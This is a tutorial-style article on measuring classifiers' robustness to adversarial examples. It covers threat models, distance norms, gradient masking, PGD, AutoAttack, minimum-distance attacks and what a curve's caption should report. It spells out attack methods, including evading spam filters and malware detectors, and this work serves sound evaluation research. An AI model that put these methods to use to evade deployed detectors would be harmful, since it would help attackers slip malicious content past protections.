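# Attack success against perturbation budget: how to build, check and report robustness curves

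## What a robustness curve measures

A robustness curve plots a classifier's accuracy against the size of the changes that an attacker may make to its inputs. Researchers in machine-learning security use it to see how well a model withstands attack and to catch mistakes in the test itself, since a sound attack cannot produce certain shapes. The horizontal axis is the perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make, measured by a stated distance. The vertical axis is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack at that budget. Plotting the attack success rate instead gives the same curve flipped vertically, provided both curves count the same inputs.

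These attacks produce adversarial examples. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks (NIST, 2025) defines these as modified test inputs that stay similar to the originals but change the model's predictions as the attacker wishes. NIST calls the attacks evasion attacks, to distinguish them from poisoning attacks, which corrupt a model during training. The modification can be too small for the human eye to detect. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made a large image classifier give wrong answers by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

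Ordinary testing is a poor way to find such failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, so random testing would rarely distinguish this system from a perfect one. An attacker who searches for the failure may find it quickly. Robust accuracy is therefore a worst-case quantity, which makes it hard to measure.

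### The attacker

A robustness curve means little without a threat model, which is a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack), such as getting a detector to label a malicious program harmless. The capability that matters for the curve is the budget, a limit on how much the attacker may change the input. Without a limit, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and a classifier that answered "dog" would be correct.

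NIST classifies attacks by the attacker's knowledge, distinguishing white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing and may only be able to send queries and read the answers. Gray-box attacks fall between the two. Most published robustness curves assume a white-box attacker. Carlini and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography from 1883 that a system's security must not depend on keeping its design secret. A practical reason is that a model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack under the same budget, but the reverse is not true.

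### Four distances

To a classifier an image is a list of numbers, one for each pixel in a grey picture and three for each pixel in a colour picture. With 8-bit images each number runs from 0 to 255, and many papers rescale it to run from 0 to 1, so that one step of brightness is 1/255. Four distances between an original and an altered image are in common use:

- ℓ0 counts the pixels that differ.
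- ℓ1 adds up the absolute differences over all pixels.
- ℓ2 is the ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences.
- ℓ∞ is the largest single difference.

If an attacker brightens one grey pixel by 3 steps and darkens another by 4, the change has size 2 under ℓ0, 7 under ℓ1, 5 under ℓ2 and 4 under ℓ∞. The choice of distance also affects how the attack looks. Biggio and Roli (2017) note in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, that a limit on ℓ1 leads to heavy changes in a few pixels, like grains of salt and pepper, while limits on ℓ2 and ℓ∞ lead to slight changes across the whole image. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the four matches human perception exactly. But anyone can compute these distances, so a claim of robustness at a given budget is precise enough to refute.

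### The ideal curve

For an input x, let d*(x) be its minimum distance, the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify it. If the model already gets x wrong, d*(x) is zero. The ideal robustness curve is then

A*(ε) = the share of test inputs with d*(x) > ε.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) defines the curve in this form. The name "robustness curve" comes from *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019), which plots error instead of accuracy, so its curve rises where this one falls. The ideal curve depends on the model, the data and the distance measure, but not on any attack.

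The example used from here on has ten images, whose true ℓ∞ minimum distances are 0, 2, 3, 5, 6, 9, 12, 14, 20 and 31, in units of 1/255. The first distance is 0 because the model gets that image wrong before any attack.

| Budget ε (in 1/255) | Minimum distances above ε | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 3, 5, 6, 9, 12, 14, 20, 31 | 90% |
| 4 | 5, 6, 9, 12, 14, 20, 31 | 70% |
| 8 | 9, 12, 14, 20, 31 | 50% |
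| 16 | 20, 31 | 20% |
| 32 | none | 0% |

The curve starts at the model's accuracy without an attack, 90%, and drops ten points at each minimum distance. An image whose minimum distance is exactly 5 counts as misclassified at budget 5, because the budget allows a change of that size. With thousands of test images, the steps are so small that the curve looks smooth.

Each step in the curve marks one input's minimum distance, so the curve is steepest where those distances are close together. The loss of 20 points between budgets 4 and 8 comes from the two images with minimum distances of 5 and 6. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) used the slope to study models trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1. On small greyscale images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST), the curves changed slope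 at about 0.1, which robust accuracy at 0.1 alone could not have shown. They cautiously interpreted this change as a possible sign of overfitting, in which training may have pushed the models' decision boundaries just past the budget used in the test without making the models much more robust beyond it.

### The measured curve

Computing d*(x) exactly for a large neural network takes an impractical amount of computation, so researchers run attacks and plot the results. A fixed-budget attack searches for an error within one value of ε, usually by increasing the model's loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. For each image, it either succeeds or fails. A minimum-distance attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error and returns a distance. On the ten images, a perfect fixed-budget attack at 8/255 would leave five correct answers, which gives one point of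 the curve. A perfect minimum-distance attack would return the ten distances, which are enough to plot the whole curve.

Biggio and Roli prefer fixed-budget attacks for judging security. They argue that a real attacker would use the entire budget to make the model confidently wrong rather than stop at the first tiny change that works. They add that minimally changed examples support guarantees only against an average level of perturbation. The first point is fair, since an example that barely crosses the decision boundary may stop working if the model changes slightly. The second applies to papers that report only the average distance. Keeping the distance for each input lets one count how many exceed any given ε, which gives the worst case the attack could find at every budget.

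That last condition matters for both kinds of attack. If an attack fools the model with a change of size d(x), the smallest successful change, d*(x), cannot be larger, so d(x) ≥ d*(x). Replacing the true distances with the ones found can therefore only move inputs to the right on the graph, and the measured curve lies on or above the ideal one at every budget. The same holds for a fixed-budget attack, because every success is a real adversarial example within the budget, but the attack can fail even when one exists. Carlini and Wagner note that attacks give an upper bound on robustness, while a lower bound requires a mathematical proof, which is much harder to obtain.

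Suppose an attack always finds adversarial examples 1.5 times as far from the image as necessary. It would report distances of 0, 3, 4.5, 7.5, 9, 13.5, 18, 21, 30 and 46.5. The measured robust accuracy would be 80% at budget 4, 60% at 8, 40% at 16 and 10% at 32, instead of the true 70%, 50%, 20% and 0%. A reader who saw only the measured curve could not tell that half the apparent robustness at 16/255 was due to the attack's failure to find closer adversarial examples.

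The inequality depends on counting successful attacks correctly. A program that counted changes outside the budget, or pixel values that no image can have, as successes could push the measured curve below the true one. The inequality also applies only to the inputs tested. Ten images, or even a thousand, are a sample, and the curve for all the images the model might be given could lie above or below the curve for the sample.

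### Gradient masking

An attack that finds perturbations 50% larger than necessary overstates robustness moderately. Large overstatements usually come from gradient masking. Most strong white-box attacks follow the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. If the gradient is close to zero, random or plainly wrong, the attack moves in unhelpful directions or stops, and the evaluator records the input as robust even though adversarial examples still exist and another method may find them.

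In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented at a conference in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files by adding keywords to the files. The detectors based on support vector machines, an older type of classifier, were easy to evade, and the linear ones almost always missed the malware after 5 to 10 additions. The neural networks seemed far more robust, which Biggio and colleagues traced to flat regions in the networks' output. In the network they used, the gradient of the output g contains the factor g(1 − g), which is about 0.001 when the network is 99.9% sure that a file is malicious. The gradient there is almost zero, so for most malicious files the attack stalled after a few steps. A second version of the attack also pulled each file towards the features of known harmless files, which gave it a direction to follow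 even where the output was flat. It evaded the networks markedly more often, so their apparent robustness was largely due to the limitations of the first attack.

The attack success rate on a robustness curve can be nearly 100 percentage points too low. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the softened outputs of another network, appeared to cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built three new attacks, for ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, that succeeded on 100% of images. They concluded that distillation gave little security benefit over an ordinary network.

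Other defenses had the same problem. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, whose creators claimed white-box robustness without proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Some contained steps with no usable derivative, some added randomness when classifying, and some chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. Attacks adapted to each defense, within the budgets its creators had set, broke six of the seven completely and the other in part. Four of the seven, tested without any additional protection, fell to 0% accuracy. A model trained directly on adversarial examples of small colour photographs showed no sign of masking and kept 47% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, about 8/255. A gap between the measured and ideal curves is therefore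 not inevitable at this scale, but evaluators cannot detect one from the measured curve alone and need other ways to look for it.

### From spam filters to the 2019 checklist

Robustness curves predate concern about deep networks. Biggio and Roli date the first adversarial examples to 2004, when researchers tricked linear spam filters by changing a few words in an email. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017) turned such tricks into a standard test in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, which first appeared in a journal in 2014. They trained eight spam filters on 10,000 emails and plotted performance on the next 10,000 against the number of words a spammer could insert or disguise in each message, an ℓ0 budget. The filters performed almost equally without an attack, but under attack they all declined, at different rates. Performance reached zero between 30 and 50 words, meaning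 that every spam message in the test got through.

That experiment used a linear filter, which gives every word a weight and adds the weights up. The optimal attack changes the most heavily weighted words first until the budget runs out. Because this attack can be computed exactly, the measured curve is the ideal curve. Researchers who later studied neural networks had no exact solution, but they kept using the same kind of graph. Biggio and Roli called this graph a "security evaluation curve" and recommended it for comparing both attacks and defenses.

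Carlini and colleagues published their checklist for evaluating defenses in February 2019, by which time most proposed defenses had turned out to rest on incorrect or incomplete tests. They recommended plotting attack success against perturbation budget, then checking that success rises with the budget and eventually reaches 100%, and that accuracy at high distortion falls to the level of random guessing. They included each item because they knew of several broken evaluations whose flaw it would have exposed.

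Researchers have been slow to report robustness across a range of budgets. Risse and colleagues reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 and found that 12 gave results for a single budget, while only five examined a wide range. In 2026 Scionis and colleagues still objected that benchmarks rank models at one arbitrary value of ε.

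## Stating the distance, the sample and the rule for success

Before running an attack, an evaluator must decide how to measure changes to an image, what counts as a success and which images to test. Each choice can change the curve even when the model and the attack stay the same. These choices rarely have a single right answer, but readers can compare two curves only if they know what each evaluator chose.

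### The norm

Many published tests use the photograph collections CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger images in 1,000 classes. For CIFAR-10, Scionis and colleagues use the customary budgets of 12 under ℓ1, 0.5 under ℓ2 and 8/255 under ℓ∞, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

Each of these budgets allows changes that the other forbids. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. Changing every number by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. An attacker with that ℓ2 budget can instead change a single number by half the brightness scale, about sixteen times as far as the ℓ∞ budget allows. A curve for one distance therefore cannot replace a curve for another.

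The ℓ∞ distance is the most widely studied, so there are more published results to compare with, and its budget carries over between image sizes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust models, lets ImageNet models work at different resolutions but tests them all at 4/255, because ℓ∞ limits each pixel value separately. Under ℓ2, the same change per pixel becomes twice as large when an image's width and height double. For other kinds of data, Carlini and colleagues suggest ℓ0 for yes-or-no features, and note that for malware the size of the change may not matter, as long as the altered program still does its damage.

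### Pixel scale and valid range

A budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale is 8/255, or about 0.0314, on the 0-to-1 scale. Researchers often shorten this to 0.031, which Athalye and colleagues equate with 8/256. The difference is small, but in an 8-bit image it can reduce the largest allowed change from eight steps to seven. The documentation of AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, marks the models tested at 0.031 instead of 8/255 (copy at Ecosyste.ms). Leaving out the scale is riskier. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) write a single budget as 16/255 in some places and 16 in another, and a reader who saw only the 16 would have to guess the scale.

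Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, or impossible images would count as successes. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues built this limit into their attack in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013).

Shrinking a change to fit the budget and then clipping it to the valid pixel range can weaken the attack and make the model look too strong. Suppose an attack with an ℓ1 budget of 0.6 tries to brighten two pixels, with brightness 0.9 and 0.2, by 0.6 each. Many programs first shrink the change to 0.3 per pixel and then clip. The first pixel can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches the maximum of 1, so the attack uses only 0.4 of its budget. A program that handles both limits together brightens the first pixel by 0.1 and the second by 0.5, which uses the whole budget. Croce and Hein (2021) proved in *Mind the Box* that the two-step method never changes the image more than this exact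 method does, and often changes it less. They concluded that earlier work had overestimated ℓ1 robustness. The problem is worst for ℓ1 because its budgets are large compared with the range of a pixel. It doesn't occur under ℓ∞, where one pixel can't use what another leaves over.

### Total and per-pixel ℓ2 distance

Papers report at least four quantities as an ℓ2 distance or something close to it. Current benchmarks use the total, which is the square root of the summed squared changes. Szegedy and colleagues divide the summed squares by the number of pixels before taking the root, and Athalye and colleagues also report a per-pixel figure. *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2014) uses the mean square without the root. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, divide the total by the ℓ2 norm of the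 image.

Suppose an attacker changes the value of each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.05, and the original image has an ℓ2 norm of 10.

| Convention | Calculation | Reported distance |
|---|---|---|
| Total | √(784 × 0.05²) | 1.4 |
| Per pixel (root mean square) | 1.4 / √784 | 0.05 |
| Mean square | 0.05² | 0.0025 |
| Relative to the image | 1.4 / 10 | 0.14 |

The per-pixel figure is easier to compare across image sizes, but the total is easier to compare with current results. The relative figure accounts for the image's brightness, but the same value permits a smaller change to a dark image than to a bright one. For colour images, the per-pixel figure is also ambiguous, because dividing by the number of pixels instead of the number of values makes it √3, or about 1.7, times larger.

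Experts can misstate the distance too. Athalye and colleagues give the per-pixel budget of their attack on Guo and colleagues' defense as 0.005 in a table but 0.05 in the text, where they equate it with a relative distance of 0.01. Dividing the per-pixel distance by the relative distance gives the typical brightness of the images. A budget of 0.005 gives a plausible 0.5, but 0.05 gives 5, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 1, so 0.05 is almost certainly a misprint.

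### Targeted and untargeted success

The success rate over all images and the robust accuracy add up to 100% for an untargeted attack. They may not for a targeted attack, because some images can be misclassified as a class other than the one the attacker chose.

Engstrom and colleagues measured both targeted success and accuracy on an ImageNet model trained with a defense called adversarial logit pairing. Under their targeted attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, the model predicted the chosen class for 98.6% of images, the correct class for 0.6% and other wrong classes for the remaining 0.8%. The share of other wrong classes can be much larger when an attack is weaker or the budget smaller. If a targeted attack on the ten example images reached its target on three and some other wrong class on two, its success rate would be 30% and the model's accuracy 50%. Subtracting the success rate from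 100% would incorrectly give an accuracy of 70%.

Which rule to use depends on what the evaluator wants to show. For an attack, targeted success is more impressive because producing a chosen error is harder than producing any error. Athalye and colleagues preferred it on ImageNet, where an untargeted attack can succeed by making the model label a German shepherd as a Doberman. For a defense, resisting untargeted attacks is the stronger result, since a model that resists only targeted attacks may still give many wrong answers. Engstrom and colleagues' untargeted attack reduced the same model's accuracy to 0.1%. A robustness curve meant to support a defense should therefore count any error as a successful attack.

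The evaluator can still search with targeted attacks under that rule. Carlini and colleagues point out that aiming at each wrong class in turn sometimes works better than pushing the model away from the right one. Scionis and colleagues aim at the nine most likely wrong classes and accept any misclassification. Calling such a test "targeted" would describe the search but mislead readers about what the success rate counts.

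Repeated attempts also need a rule. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark of decision models for text and images, gives one rate that counts an input as broken if any altered version of it works, and another that counts every version separately. If exactly one of five versions works for each input, the first rate is 100% and the second is 20%. A robustness curve needs the first rate, because the curve describes the worst case for each input. Models that use randomness need a rule too, since they can give different answers for the same image on different runs. For one such defense, Athalye and colleagues found 0% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.031. When they required an image to fool the model ten times out of ten, they could say only that accuracy was below 10%.

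### Images the model already gets wrong

At budget 8, a perfect attack leaves the model wrong on five of the ten example images, including the one it got wrong before the attack. The success rate is 5 out of 10, or 50%, if that image is included, and 4 out of 9, or 44%, if it is excluded. The gap is widest at budget 0, where the rates are 10% and 0%, and closes at budget 32, where both are 100%.

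Guo and colleagues count a success whenever the prediction changes, whether or not it was right to begin with, which can give yet another success rate. If the first image keeps its wrong label at budget 8, the rate is 4 out of 10, or 40%. If the attack happens to correct that label, that also counts as a success.

Initial errors can be left out because the attack did not cause them. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on models that process sound and video, excludes them so that ordinary mistakes do not inflate the success rate. *RobustBlack* (2024) adds that robust accuracy mixes a model's resistance to attack with its ordinary accuracy, which makes it hard to compare models whose ordinary accuracy differs.

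But the narrower rate can flatter a poor model. Suppose model A falls from 90% to 50% under attack and model B from 60% to 45%. Attacks succeed on 44% of the images that A first got right and on only 25% of B's, yet A still answers more images correctly. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) avoids the problem by giving the success rate over initially correct images alongside accuracy over all images. A curve of robust accuracy over all images, with the accuracy at budget 0 marked, contains the same information, because

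success rate over initially correct images = 1 − robust accuracy / clean accuracy,

where clean accuracy means accuracy without an attack. For the ten images this is 1 − 50/90, or 44%.

The formula holds only if the attack corrects none of the model's initial errors. If it corrects some by accident, the number of correct predictions falls by less than the number of images the attack caused the model to misclassify. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared an estimate of the success rate based on overall accuracies with the actual rate for 36 models and 19 attacks. Because of these accidental corrections, the estimate was too low by 3.09 percentage points on average.

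Accuracy under attack may also be calculated over only some of the test images. Athalye and colleagues report 32.8% for a randomized ImageNet defense, counting only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. If the model's clean accuracy was 78%, like that of the undefended network they used, its accuracy under attack over all images would be about 26%.

### Sampling error and shared images

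If a model's accuracy is p on n randomly chosen images, the 95% interval for its accuracy on all images extends about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on either side of p. At 50% accuracy, that is 3.1 percentage points with 1,000 images, 1.4 with 5,000 and 1.0 with 10,000. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many images.

Evaluators accept small samples because strong attacks are slow. Scionis and colleagues use 1,000 images for each model and distance. Croce and colleagues use 5,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and publish the list. They also ran AutoAttack with four random seeds on each of four models, and robust accuracy varied with a standard deviation below 0.02 points. The choice of images therefore adds far more uncertainty than AutoAttack's randomness.

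Testing two models on the same images removes much of this uncertainty from the comparison, because an unusually hard sample lowers both scores. Suppose model A classifies 520 of 1,000 images correctly under attack and model B classifies 500 correctly. With a separate sample for each model, the interval for the 2-point difference is about 4.4 points either way, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If the models are instead tested on the same images, and both get 490 right, only A gets another 30 right and only B gets another 10 right, the difference depends only on the 40 images where they disagree. The interval shrinks to about 1.2 points either way, and the evaluator can conclude that A is more accurate at this budget against the attack used.

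Success rates are harder to compare between models when they count only the images each model first classified correctly, because each model then has its own denominator. *DecisionRobust* uses such model-specific sets and also drops invalid attack responses, so two models' rates may be based on different images. To compare two models with these rates, an evaluator can test only the images that both first classify correctly and report how many remain.

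### Published practice and the caption

In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) describe three recurring problems in tests of attacks. First, researchers choose different models and measures, with some reporting success at a fixed budget and others a median distance. Second, software libraries contain rewritten attacks that nobody has checked against the original code. Third, some attacks get more computation than others through restarts or extra tuning. Cinà and colleagues cite examples of each problem but do not count how many papers have it. Their formula divides successes by all images, unlike *SoundBreak* and *DecisionRobust*, and as printed it mistakenly checks the model's answer to the original image instead of the altered one.

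They have firmer evidence on software from *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark for testing attacks under equal conditions, and summarize results for 102 attacks on nine networks. One measure is optimality, which compares an attack's curve with the best result that any attack in the pool found for each image. On CIFAR-10, the APGD attack scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues trace such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the loss function. Readers therefore need more than an attack's name to reproduce a curve.

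Athalye and colleagues' example of a complete claim gives the accuracy, the distance, the budget and the attacker's access to the model. A curve's caption, or the text beside it, needs a few more facts:

- the distance, including which version of ℓ2, and the pixel scale and valid range;
- the rule for success, including how it treats targets, repeated attempts and randomness;
- the dataset, the number of images and how the evaluator chose them;
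- the clean accuracy, and whether initial errors count;
- the attacker's knowledge, and the attack's software and settings;
- the sampling error.

For a test on CIFAR-10, such a caption might read: "The curves show robust accuracy on 1,000 randomly chosen test images, the same for all models. Clean accuracy is 90%, and images misclassified before the attack count as errors at every budget. The attack is white-box and succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class. The budget limits the ℓ∞ distance, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1 and perturbed images clipped to that range. Bands show 95% sampling intervals. The appendix gives the attack code and settings."

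## Computing the curve

An evaluator can build a robustness curve point by point with a fixed-budget attack, or all at once with a minimum-distance attack. Either way, a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is, so most of the effort goes into making the attack stronger.

### Projected gradient descent

The most popular fixed-budget attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it both to test models and to train them. For an ℓ∞ budget, it repeats one update:

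xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the altered image after t steps, y is the correct label and L is the loss. The gradient ∇L has one entry for each pixel value, and the sign of that entry shows whether raising or lowering the value increases the loss. The attack moves every value by the step size α in the direction that increases the loss. Each value must stay within ε of the original and between 0 and 1, so the projection Π then moves any value outside that range to the nearest allowed value.

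Suppose a pixel has brightness 100 on the 0-to-255 scale, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. If the gradient's sign at that pixel stays positive, the pixel goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, then stays at 108 because the projection cancels any further increase. The pixel can move back down if changes elsewhere in the image alter the gradient and flip its sign. Under ℓ2, the attack follows the gradient itself instead of its signs, and the projection shrinks the whole change when its length exceeds ε.

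The attack needs many steps because a gradient describes the loss only near the current image. A one-step version, the fast gradient sign method, left Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model with 56.1% accuracy at 8/255. Seven steps of PGD left 50.0%, and 20 steps left 45.8%.

PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, since different starts can lead to different errors. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher losses. Their evidence is limited to the loss they chose, however, and a poorly chosen loss can cause PGD to miss errors from every start.

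Most PGD attacks use the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. Suppose a model's raw scores for three classes, called logits, are 10, 8 and 3, and the first class is correct. Then p is 0.88. Multiplying all the model's logits by 100 would change none of its predictions, but p would round to 1 and the gradient of the loss would round to 0, so PGD would have no direction to follow.

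Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed a loss that avoids this, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(correct logit − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

In the example it equals −(10 − 8)/(10 − 3), or −0.29, with or without the multiplication. The choice of loss can greatly affect the attack's success. On one CIFAR-10 model, Croce and Hein's improved version of PGD reduced accuracy from 81.3% to 79.7% with the cross-entropy loss and to 41.2% with a targeted form of DLR.

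### AutoAttack

Auto-PGD (APGD) is an improved version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with a step of 2ε and checks progress at set points, which for a 100-step run come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved and the step size has not changed since then. After each halving, it restarts from the best point found. The large early steps let it explore the whole region within the budget, and the smaller later steps refine the best result.

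Croce and Hein combined two forms of APGD with two older attacks to make AutoAttack:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss, run once for 100 steps.
- APGD with the targeted DLR loss, run for 100 steps towards each of the nine most likely wrong classes.
- FAB, a minimum-distance attack, also run for 100 steps towards each of nine classes.
- Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

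An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks finds an error within the budget. The settings are the same for every model, so an evaluator has nothing to tune and is less likely to weaken the test by accident. The last two attacks also offer some protection against gradient masking. Square Attack does not use gradients. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) introduced FAB and shows that rescaling a model's outputs does not affect the attack.

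Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models. It found a lower accuracy than the model's original paper reported for all but one, and the gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a result that had taken 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

Each AutoAttack run gives one point on the curve, and an evaluator can get more by repeating the attack at other budgets. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs it at varying ℓ∞ budgets on 1,024 validation images.

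### A grid of budgets

With any fixed-budget attack, the basic procedure is a loop:

1. Choose a list of budgets, placed more densely where accuracy falls quickly.
2. At each budget, attack every image that the model classifies correctly.
3. Check each altered image against the budget and the valid pixel range, and record whether the model misclassifies it.
4. Divide the number of images still classified correctly by the total number of images.

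Running PGD for 100 steps on 1,000 images at each of ten budgets takes up to 1,000 × 10 × 100 = 1,000,000 steps. Each step needs a forward pass to compute the model's output and a backward pass to compute the gradient. Papers often count each pass as a query, which brings the total to as many as two million queries. Twenty random starts per image would raise that to 40 million. A graphics processor can handle hundreds of small images at once, so two million queries is manageable for most CIFAR-10 models.

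Longer attacks on larger datasets require more computation. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) puts the long-standing recommendation at 1,000 steps or more, and compares the computation for one such test on ImageNet with that for 100 rounds of training on the whole dataset. The paper's method stops the attack when it returns to an earlier image, because PGD's fixed step size means it would then repeat the same steps forever. This saves up to 96% of the computation, depending on the model, and the paper obtains exactly the same robustness estimate as with standard PGD.

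Evaluators can also reuse successes, because an adversarial example within 4/255 is also within 8/255. With a perfect attack, 9 of the ten example images need a run at budget 4, 7 at budget 8, 5 at budget 16 and 2 at budget 32. That makes 23 runs, instead of the 40 needed to attack every image at every budget.

The step size should change with the budget. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model against seven steps of 2/255 at a budget of 8/255. These steps can move a pixel by up to 14/255, more than enough to reach the edge of the budget. At a budget of 32/255, the same attack starting from the original image could still move a pixel by at most 14/255, so the measured curve would be flat beyond that point even if the model were not robust. At a budget of 1/255, each step would move every pixel with a nonzero gradient to one edge of its allowed range, so the attack could not try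 values in between.

A simple remedy is to make α a fixed fraction of ε. Croce and Hein compared steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on 43 models, with and without momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Among these versions of ordinary PGD, momentum with a step of ε/4 most often gave the lowest accuracy. Four steps of that size reach the edge of the budget, which leaves most of a 100-step run for refinement.

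If α stays fixed instead, the number of steps has to grow with the budget. Carlini and colleagues' rule of thumb is that it should be proportional to the allowed distortion and inversely proportional to the step size, so four times the budget needs about four times as many steps. Scaling α removes this reason for longer runs, but the search may still be harder at large budgets.

### Binary search for each image

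Carlini and colleagues recommend using binary search to find the smallest budget at which the attack breaks each image, instead of testing every budget. With ten budgets on the list, the first attack uses one near the middle. If it succeeds, the search continues among the smaller budgets, and if it fails, among the larger ones. This takes at most four attacks per image, so the example above needs at most 400,000 steps instead of a million.

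The search can also find distances that are not on a preset list of budgets. *AttackBench* starts at 1/255 for ℓ∞ and doubles the budget after each failure, or halves it after each success, until it has one budget at which the attack fails and a larger one at which it succeeds. It then repeatedly tries the midpoint. For an image with a minimum distance of 9/255, a perfect attack would fail at 1, 2, 4 and 8 (in units of 1/255) and succeed at 16. It would then succeed at 12, 10 and 9 and fail at 8.5 and 8.75. These ten runs place the distance between 8.75 and 9. At 100 steps per run, 1,000 images again take a million steps, but yield 1,000 distances instead of ten points on the curve.

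Binary search assumes that an attack which fails at one budget will also fail at every smaller one. This is true of a perfect attack but may not be true of a real one. Suppose an attack can break an image at 3/255 but, because of gradient masking or bad luck, fails at 4/255 and 8/255. The search described above would fail at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, then look only at larger budgets and never try 3/255. The distance it reports is still that of a real adversarial example, but it is much too large.

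The assumption also makes binary search useless for checking that success rises with the budget. The search gives each image one threshold and counts the image as broken at every budget above it, so the resulting success rate cannot fall as the budget grows. Reusing successes from smaller budgets has the same effect. To run the check, an evaluator has to attack the same images separately at each budget and keep the raw results.

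### Minimum-distance attacks

A minimum-distance attack has to make the change small while also causing an error. Carlini and Wagner turned the two aims into one quantity to minimize. For a change δ under ℓ2, it is

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( highest other logit − target logit, 0 ).

The first term is the squared size of the change. The second is positive while some other class scores higher than the target class, and zero otherwise. The constant c sets the balance between them. If c is too small, the attack stays near the original image and never causes an error. If c is too large, the second term dominates and the attack changes the image more than necessary. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while with c above 1 it always succeeded but found larger changes.

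The best value of c is usually the smallest that works, and it differs between images, so the attack runs a binary search over c. Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of 10,000 steps when they compared versions of the attack. That is 200,000 steps per image, or 200 million for 1,000 images. Most of these steps were a precaution, since 92% of the time the optimizer was within 5% of the best result after 1,000 steps.

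The attack changes a variable w rather than the pixels themselves, and sets each pixel to ½(tanh(w) + 1), which keeps it in the valid range of 0 to 1. Afterwards it rounds the pixels to whole brightness levels. Rounding can undo a very small change, so Carlini and Wagner count successes only after this step.

The ℓ∞ distance needs a different penalty, because it depends only on the largest change. Gradient descent can go back and forth between two changes, reducing one while the other grows past it. Carlini and Wagner therefore penalize every change larger than a threshold, and lower the threshold by 10% each time all the changes are below it.

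Newer methods avoid the search over c. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports ℓ2 distances comparable to the best of its time in as few as 100 steps, by treating the direction of the change and its size separately. APGDmin, which Scionis and colleagues built from APGD, adjusts the budget during a single run:

1. It uses the gradient to estimate how far away the nearest error is, and takes this distance as its first budget.
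2. It makes an APGD step and projects the result onto the current budget.
3. If the model misclassifies the new image, it saves the image if the change is the smallest so far, and shrinks the budget towards the smallest successful change. Otherwise, it enlarges the budget.
4. It repeats the second and third steps with smaller and smaller adjustments, and scales the step size with the budget.

The budget alternately grows and shrinks, gradually settling near the decision boundary. Scionis and colleagues run each attack for 500 steps, so a single run on 1,000 images takes 500,000 steps, half as many as the grid of ten budgets.

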